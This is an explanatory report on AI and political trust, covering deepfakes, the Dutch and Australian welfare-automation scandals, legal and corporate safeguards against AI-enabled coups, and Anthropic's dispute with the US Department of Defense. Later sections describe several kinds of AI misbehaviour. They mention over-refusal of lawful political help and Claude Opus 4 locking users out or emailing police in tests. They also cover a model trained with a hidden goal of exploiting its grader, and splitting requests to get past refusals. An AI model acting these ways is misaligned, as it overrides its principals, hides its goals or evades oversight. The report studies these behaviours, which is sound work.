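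Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but thought worse of Pelosi and Buma anyway. The damage was greatest among people who had liked them. A fact-check made people more doubtful of the video but did not repair the politicians' reputations. This counts against one explanation, that viewers thought worse of the politicians because they weren't certain the video was fake. Somebody who thinks a video is 80% likely to be fake still has a reason to think slightly worse of the person in it, but increasing their doubt should then have reduced the damage.

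Most of the damage faded within a week, and the deepfakes didn't change viewers' political opinions. The experiment measured feelings about two politicians, so it can't show that deepfakes lower trust in government. Its videos, made in 2021, had visible flaws, and more realistic fakes might fool more people.

Realistic video may not make false stories more convincing. *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* describes experiments with 5,724 Americans in the autumn of 2020, in which people saw false stories about the Democrat Elizabeth Warren in a social media feed. Deepfake video deceived 42% of them, fake audio 44% and plain text 42%. If written lies work as well as deepfakes, AI may mainly make lies cheaper to produce, and there is less reason to expect trust to collapse suddenly.

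### When politicians call true stories fake

Deepfakes can also help a politician caught doing something wrong, because he can claim that the evidence is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) measured it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals, followed by an invented response from the politician. In some responses he said that nobody could know what was true any more, and in others he blamed political opponents for spreading false stories.

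Both kinds of response raised support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, and they worked better than apologising or saying nothing. They mostly failed when participants saw a video of the scandal. People evidently treated video as strong proof, but the experiments took place before AI could make very realistic videos cheaply, so the result may no longer hold.

Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed people an authentic video of a political speech along with an accusation that it was misinformation or disinformation. The accusation made the speech seem less credible, and the effect lasted three days among the 788 people who completed the second survey. The accusation didn't change people's views on the policy in the speech. The two studies are compatible, because people may doubt a video a little more without forgiving the politician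 in it.

Schiff and colleagues found no fall in general trust in the media, so one false denial may help a politician escape blame without making people more cynical overall. But a single invented press statement was unlikely to reduce general trust, and a public that hears such denials every week might react differently.

### Whether warnings do harm

Warnings about deepfakes from governments, journalists and AI companies could themselves lower trust. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that warnings made people more likely to think genuine videos were fake and did not help them recognise manipulated ones. This would benefit a politician who wants to deny a real recording.

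*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports a June 2024 experiment with 1,985 Americans. A quarter of them read about campaigns that used AI to deceive voters, half, in two groups, read about more ordinary uses of AI, and the rest read nothing about it. Those who read about deception were more worried and felt less in control of their own lives. Among them, 38% supported stopping the development and use of AI altogether, compared with 29% of those who read nothing. But they didn't judge elections to be significantly less fair.

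A further experiment with 4,451 people named the party responsible for the deception. Democrats, Republicans and independents all disapproved of the deception, but none of the three groups lowered its rating of that party. A party that uses deceptive AI may lose no support among voters, while AI developers face more demands for regulation.

Jungherr and colleagues write that such deception "erodes public trust", but they measured no change in trust in elections. They might still be right about the longer run. In their sample of 3,333 news articles about AI in American elections, about 64% discussed deception and only 9% discussed how campaigns use AI to organise their work or reach voters. Many participants had probably read such coverage before the experiment, so one more short text may have had little effect.

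An Australian experiment could give a more direct answer. *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy* (Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca, 2025) describes a plan to survey about 3,500 adults in December 2025. Each would read about an investigation into AI-generated falsehoods after an imaginary election, then say whether they would trust the result. The accounts would differ in who had investigated, how common the falsehoods were and how many voters could recognise them. The trial's registry entry lists no findings so far. Findings would help electoral commissions decide whether to announce that they have found AI-generated lies.

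### AI that raises confidence in elections

AI can also be used to protect confidence in elections that deserve it. Prebunking means warning people about a particular false claim and explaining what is wrong with it before they encounter it. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested this on 5,432 registered American voters in the 12 days before the 2024 presidential election.

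Some participants received prebunking, either by reading an AI-written article or by talking with a chatbot, about rumours of voting by non-citizens or of dead people on the electoral roll. The others got AI-written material about unrelated subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that repeated the rumours. People who had received the prebunking believed the rumours less, and the effect was still there when 4,385 participants answered questions again after the election.

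Prebunking also raised trust in the election, but the effect did not last. Linegar and colleagues think the election result overwhelmed it, because voters usually become more confident in the count when their side wins and less so when it loses. The article reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did, but only a tenth of the participants were assigned to the article, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

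The result shows that AI-generated political content does not necessarily lower trust. These rumours concerned a country where researchers have found little evidence of significant fraud, so the participants' new confidence was justified. But a government that rigs elections could use the same method to persuade people that reports of rigging are false.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Governments can also lose trust by using software badly. The Dutch tax office paid parents a childcare allowance and later checked whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score each application for the risk of mistakes, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

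The tax office interpreted the law to mean that a small mistake could cost a family its whole allowance for the year. Parents who had missed a signature or part of a payment to the childcare provider sometimes had to repay tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that a parent had acted on purpose or with gross negligence, they refused to let that parent repay in instalments. Families went into debt, and some lost their homes.

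The OECD writes that an AI system led the Dutch government to wrongly accuse 26,000 families of fraud. That number is a common early estimate, and the government has since recognised well over 30,000 parents as victims. The OECD also blames the software too much. Officials used the model to select which files to review, but small mistakes became ruinous debts because of the law and the officials' own decisions. Some cases did not involve the model. In one investigation, officials suspected a single childcare agency and stopped the allowances of more than 200 families who used it.

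Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Two months later, his party came first in the general election. Statistics Netherlands found that the share of people who trusted the lower house of parliament fell from about half in 2020 to about a quarter in 2022. The affair probably contributed to that fall, as did a record-long negotiation over the next government, disputes about farming and the end of the unusually high trust of the early pandemic. Comparing affected parents with similar unaffected parents would give better evidence of the affair's effect on trust than these national figures.

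### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm on a larger scale with simpler software. Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every two weeks. The welfare agency compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. Where it had no better information, it assumed that people had earned their income evenly across the year.

A casual worker might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly report no income while on benefits. The system would average her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, count $1,000 as undeclared income in each fortnight she was on benefits, and calculate a debt. To avoid the debt, she would have to find old payslips and prove the calculation wrong.

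Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. At its peak, the automated scheme sent about that many notices in a week. A federal court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission, which called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023, heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

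The OECD found that, after the scandal, trust in the Australian government rose between 2021 and 2023 and slightly again by 2025, when Australia was one of only eight countries in its survey where a majority trusted the national government. In 2022, voters had replaced the government responsible, and the new one held the inquiry. The national average doesn't measure how the people who received the notices felt, but it suggests that a country can recover from such a scandal if it can change its government and expose what happened.

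Robodebt involved no AI in today's sense. It learned nothing from data, and a clerk could have done the calculation by hand. The Dutch model did learn from data, but it was far simpler than an LLM and made no final decisions. The OECD also cites the British Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers because of faults in ordinary accounting software. In all three cases, officials believed a computer's output over the people accused. More capable AI might make fewer mistakes, but each one could be harder to dispute than Robodebt's, because Robodebt's victims could at least check the calculation.

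### Whether mistrust leads to unrest or strong leaders

People who lose trust in government may protest or give up on politics. East Germans who had lived among more Stasi informers were less likely to vote. In surveys from 25 countries, Hooghe and Marien (2013), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Relation between Political Trust and Forms of Political Participation in Europe*, found that people with less political trust were less likely to contact politicians or work for a party, but more likely to sign petitions, demonstrate or boycott products. These are peaceful and lawful ways to complain, and their use does not mean that a democracy is unstable.

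The United States shows how weak the link between low trust in government and violent instability can be. Trust there has been very low since 2007, yet only one transfer of power in that time has met with large-scale violence. On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol to stop Congress confirming his defeat. General trust in government had been 20% the previous August, about the same as in 2015, but by January millions of people had come to believe the false claim that the election had been stolen. Trump and his allies spread it through speeches, television and social media without needing AI. Distrust of elections may therefore be a better warning sign than distrust of government in general. Fake recordings about vote-rigging and swarms of fake accounts could make people distrust elections more.

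There is better evidence that mistrust helps parties that attack the political establishment. *Expressing or Fuelling Discontent?* (Rooduijn, van der Brug and de Lange, 2016) draws on repeated interviews with the same Dutch voters between 2008 and 2013. Discontent with politics made people more likely to support populist parties, and supporting those parties then made them more discontented. Voting for a populist party is still different from wanting a ruler without checks on his power.

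In El Salvador, distrust of the old parties helped Nayib Bukele into office, and trust in him then let him remove the limits on his power. He won the presidency in 2019 by running against two discredited parties. Since 2022 his government has detained more than 80,000 people under emergency powers, and in 2025 his allies in the legislature abolished presidential term limits. He remains very popular, largely because murders have fallen steeply. A survey that measured only trust in government would show an improvement and miss the removal of those limits.

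### When distrust protects people

Mistrust of government appears to reduce support for surveillance, rather than increasing it and so reinforcing the loop between unrest and control. Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, surveyed 1,448 Americans in the months after the September 2001 attacks. People who trusted the government less were less willing to give up civil liberties for security, however threatened they felt. The Patriot Act, which greatly extended surveillance powers, became law in October 2001, when trust in the government was at its highest for three decades.

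Rulers also have an interest in keeping people from learning enough to distrust them. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) told some Chinese students that the government could use social credit systems, which reward and punish people's conduct, to repress its critics, and support for the systems fell. In a national survey, people who had heard about the systems from state media were more supportive. Approval of surveillance may therefore be high partly because the state has kept its repressive uses out of the news.

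Surveys of general trust don't reliably show whether people have noticed a particular abuse. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the American government was collecting the telephone records of millions of its citizens. CBS and *The New York Times* found trust in government at 20% a few days before the revelations and 17% in November, but a government shutdown in between would have lowered it anyway. Pew found 26% before the revelations and 24% in February 2014. People may have lost confidence in the intelligence agencies without changing their view of the government as a whole, which most of them already didn't trust.

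The political scientist Pippa Norris argues in *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022) that trust is good only when it matches how trustworthy an institution is. People who trust a corrupt government are open to abuse, and people who distrust an honest one may reject a vaccine or an accurate election result. By this standard, a fake bridge collapse does harm and the exposure of Robodebt does good, even if both lower reported trust in government.

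Many Australians paid debts they didn't owe because they assumed the government had calculated them correctly. Deanna Amato, a council worker in Melbourne, challenged hers in court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt had no valid basis. It had already announced that it would stop calculating debts from averaged income alone, and it later refunded hundreds of thousands of people.

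## Evidence on laws, developers' rules and other safeguards

Deanna Amato won because the law limited what the government could demand from her, and she could ask a court to enforce that limit. Most safeguards against political misuse of AI similarly restrict the people who own or run the systems. Prebunking, which prepares the public instead, is an exception.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Status | Who could remove or weaken it |
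|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on some uses of AI | Prevent mass surveillance and scoring of citizens | In force since February 2025 | EU lawmakers, or national governments that don't enforce them |
| Limits on US agencies buying personal data | Prevent surveillance without a warrant | A federal bill failed, but Montana has a law | Legislatures, or the agencies themselves where the limit is only internal policy |
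| New legal protection for civil servants | Prevent purges of officials who might refuse orders | Proposed | Legislatures, or a leader who ignores the law |
| Developers' rules | Deny help with mass surveillance and seizures of power | In force but voluntary | The developer, or a customer with enough leverage |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Prevent coups by people inside AI companies | Proposed, with some experiments | The developer, unless a law requires audits |
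| Several suppliers for military AI | Stop one company from controlling an automated army | Proposed as a rule | The government buying the systems |
| White House accord | Make companies check their own systems | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Any company that signed it |

### The European Union's bans

The EU's AI Act forbids companies and public authorities to score people on their behaviour or personality if the score leads to unfair treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. Police may not use a profile or personality traits alone to predict that somebody will commit a crime. The Act also bans indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet or security cameras to build a database, and using biometric data to infer a person's political opinions or religion.

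Police may use live face recognition in public places only to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing this, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use.

These bans have large gaps. They do not cover military or national security uses. The Act also regulates, but does not ban, police use of face recognition on recordings after an event, so police can often still identify people who attended a protest once it is over.

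Hungary came close to testing the AI Act's bans. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let police ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Critics said this would break the Act, but it was unclear whether the system counted as live recognition, because it compared still pictures with a database. Roughly 100,000 or more people marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not punish the marchers. The size of the crowd probably explains that decision better than the Act does, since the police were not responding to a ruling under the Act.

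Since August 2025, companies that break the bans have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each country decides whether to fine its own public authorities, and many were late in naming the regulators who would enforce the Act. No regulator has yet imposed a prominent fine for breaking the bans. A 2024 case under EU data protection law suggests that fines against foreign companies may be hard to enforce. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of faces from the internet. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable.

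### Bought data and protected officials

In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Agencies have avoided this requirement by buying similar records from data brokers, companies that collect them from phone apps and other sources. This matters for AI surveillance because police can buy a whole city's records and have software search them. They normally couldn't get a warrant to do that, because a warrant requires evidence about a particular person or crime.

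In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data from brokers. The Senate never voted on it. Montana passed its own restrictions in 2025, but they don't bind federal agencies. Agencies' internal policies are a weak substitute for legislation. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of the department's agencies had bought phone location data without following their own privacy rules, and that one official had used such data to track colleagues.

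In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa calls for updated legal protection for civil servants. This might, for example, forbid employers to merge messages and door records into a loyalty score, and let dismissed officials see the data used against them.

Rules limiting how governments may analyse their officials' emails are untested, and a leader could try to weaken officials' job security before using the software. The rules would do little for officials who could easily be dismissed. In January 2025, President Trump ordered changes that would make it easier to dismiss career officials whose jobs influence policy.

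### Rules written by developers

AI companies publish usage policies for their customers and separate principles for how their models should behave. OpenAI's usage policy prohibits social scoring, live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, and predicting crimes from profiles alone. These rules resemble the EU's bans but apply to customers everywhere.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, prohibits the model from ever helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is meant to refuse, as some soldiers and officials have done. To judge legitimacy, it is meant to consider whether somebody is gaining power by a fair process, remains answerable to courts and elections, and acts openly. However, Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully follow the constitution.

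There are few public tests of whether models obey a rule against helping with a coup. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, cite a December 2025 report on more general tests of safeguards, in which Britain's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. A plotter could also split the work into harmless-looking requests. For example, a model may refuse to plan a purge but agree to sort a spreadsheet of officials by how often they criticised the minister.

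Models can also be too cautious. In tests by Liu and colleagues, American models refused to help with lawful political activity in China. A model that refuses anything connected with protest could hinder people trying to stop a seizure of power.

Companies can also look for misuse and ban the customers responsible. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned an account that asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for software to track the travel of Uyghurs and other people considered "high risk". This shows companies enforce their rules at least sometimes, but a banned customer could turn to another model.

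### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms had always prohibited the Department of Defense from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made surveillance possible in ways existing law was not written to address.

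WFMD reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The disagreement was therefore largely about who should set the limits. A promise to obey the law might not satisfy Anthropic, because an agency can lawfully buy many people's phone location records and could use a model to analyse them all, which many people would call mass surveillance.

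The government argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of essential AI that keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the military. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

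On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth called the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and told defence contractors to stop all business with it. Three days earlier, he had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions under a law for products essential to national security. Judge Rita Lin found it hard to reconcile that threat with the label.

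Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it, and had imposed the penalties without giving the company a fair chance to respond. She stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result by two votes to one when it reviewed a second designation, made under another law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority held that this law does not require a supplier to have malicious intent. For the majority, it was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and so put lives at risk. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

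The two courts also viewed Anthropic's control over its models differently. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter a model or shut it down once the department had installed it, and that the government tested each new model before using it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court accepted that Anthropic could still influence the software because it trained the model and could in theory supply changed versions.

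The department has stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*) and may keep them out of its systems and contract work. Lin's ruling against the wider restrictions still stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that companies could otherwise be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

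The dispute doesn't show whether Anthropic's terms ever prevented any surveillance. The terms were only a contractual promise, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, scored the risk of each request, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the software couldn't block anything.

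The case is better evidence of what a government can do when a developer refuses. Harris and Cho report that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Anthropic could afford to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, since its revenue that month was running at more than $47 billion a year. The wider penalties were a much greater threat. Anthropic told the court that they could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company facing losses on that scale might have given in.

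### Forethought's proposed remedies

Forethought proposes remedies for each of the three advantages that it thinks could make a coup possible. To prevent an AI workforce from obeying one leader, it proposes requiring government AI to follow the law and not serve partisan interests, and barring any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. To prevent AI models from having secret loyalties, it wants outsiders to examine the models, their training data and the code used to train them. It also wants security inside AI companies to be strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with a model. To prevent exclusive access, it says developers should share their best systems with several independent organisations and disclose how they use their computing power.

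Some developers have adopted part of the first remedy by writing rules against helping with seizures of power. The package as a whole is only a proposal. Forethought wants governments to require the measures through laws and purchasing contracts.

An experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) gives some support to audits. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but could not inspect its internal workings or training data, failed. The hidden goal was to exploit flaws in the system that graded the model's answers, and the training data included documents about those flaws. A company executive who secretly trained a model to be loyal to them would try to leave no such documents. The experiment therefore suggests that auditors need access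 to a model's internal workings or training data, but it does not show that they would catch someone who hid the evidence well.

Buying military AI from several suppliers would limit the damage from a secret loyalty that an audit missed. If three companies each equipped a third of an automated army, a secret loyalty in one company's systems would leave the other two-thirds unaffected. That might not be enough, since Davidson thinks a tenth of the forces could carry out a coup if the rest did nothing. The other suppliers' systems would also need orders, or standing rules, to resist a coup.

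A government with several possible suppliers can also replace one that refuses more easily. Suppose a government asks eight companies for help with illegal surveillance, and each has a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all eight refuse is 43%, so the government will probably find a willing supplier. A law that applied to all eight would be a stronger protection than separate company policies.

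Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to taking power, but thinks some would be hard for one person to remove, such as government oversight and terms of service that the software itself enforces. It also suggests that some leaders might never think of seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, it hopes rivals will agree on protections before anyone knows who will be ahead, but a president who already commands the army and expects to stay in office has less reason to agree.

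### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that its controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of oversight.

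The accord could reduce the danger from inside a company, because an executive would find it harder to change a model if auditors reported to board members who didn't answer to him. But the threats listed in it are cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into other systems. Auditors checking a model's alignment might look for a secret loyalty, but the accord has no specific provision for this. It also doesn't limit the government's own use of AI.

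Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable, so the six companies can abandon it at any time. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no single testing method and creates no common government-appointed auditor. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after very different checks. The accord says that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Until then, the most useful evidence will be whether companies publish the auditors' findings and what happens when an auditor finds a serious problem.

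### Wider access and more dangerous users

If only a few people have the best AI, they may be able to use it against everyone else. But giving it to everyone also gives it to criminals and hostile governments. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos instead of restricting it to selected partners, journalists and opposition parties would have had the same hacking tool as a president, but so would people who attack hospitals. Nobody could have withdrawn the weights once they were published.

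Forethought proposes sharing access to a model among several independent organisations without giving it to everyone. A legislature, courts and rival companies might use the model through the developer's servers, which would let the developer watch for misuse. This is a sensible compromise for dangerous abilities such as hacking. However, somebody has to choose the organisations, and whoever runs the servers can cut them off, so in an attempted coup the leader's opponents might lose access when they needed it.

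Security rules can also reduce access more than officials intend. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Harris and Cho report that Anthropic responded by turning off both models for all customers, including Americans. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

### Who oversees the overseers

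A government agency that could inspect every AI company and stop unsafe projects might catch an executive planning a coup, but a president planning one could use the agency to threaten companies that refused to help him and approve those that cooperated. Lin's finding of retaliation against Anthropic suggests that this is a realistic concern, although the government in that case was acting as a customer, not a regulator.

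Supporters of oversight can reply that leaving companies alone also concentrates power, in the companies themselves. Forethought proposes building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and avoiding a single central AI project unless one is needed to reduce other risks. Courts and outside auditors could add checks. Splitting oversight among several bodies makes it harder to abuse, but may make it slower. It also depends on each body being willing to act. A legislature controlled by the president's party may not challenge the president, even if it has good experts.

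### When a model refuses an order

Hegseth's complaint about veto power would apply to any model that sometimes refuses its government's orders. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a president. If every ministry relied on the same model, the people who wrote its rules could block policies they merely disliked. Anthropic even wrote the instruction to refuse its own illegitimate requests, and could change it.

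One reply is that an obedient model is not neutral either, because it gives all the power to whoever commands it. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, and replacing them with machines that never refuse would remove that protection. A developer's influence is also limited if it publishes its rules in advance, keeps them few and lets the customer go elsewhere. This is a good defence of Anthropic's two restrictions, which the department knew about before it signed, but it would be a poor one for a hidden rule or a company with no competitors.

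How a model resists also matters. A model that declines a task leaves people free to do it themselves or to ask a court, whereas one that tries to stop them makes a political decision of its own. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the media and the police in response to apparent wrongdoing. Similar behaviour in a defence ministry could expose a coup, but it could also wreck a lawful operation that the model had misclassified.

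Legislators could take much of this decision away from companies and generals by writing the limits into law. Congress could define mass surveillance to include searching purchased location records without a warrant, and require a human to approve lethal strikes. "All lawful uses" would then exclude the uses that worried Anthropic, and the same limits would apply to every supplier. Developers would still have to decide what a model should do when a president and a court disagreed about what the law meant.
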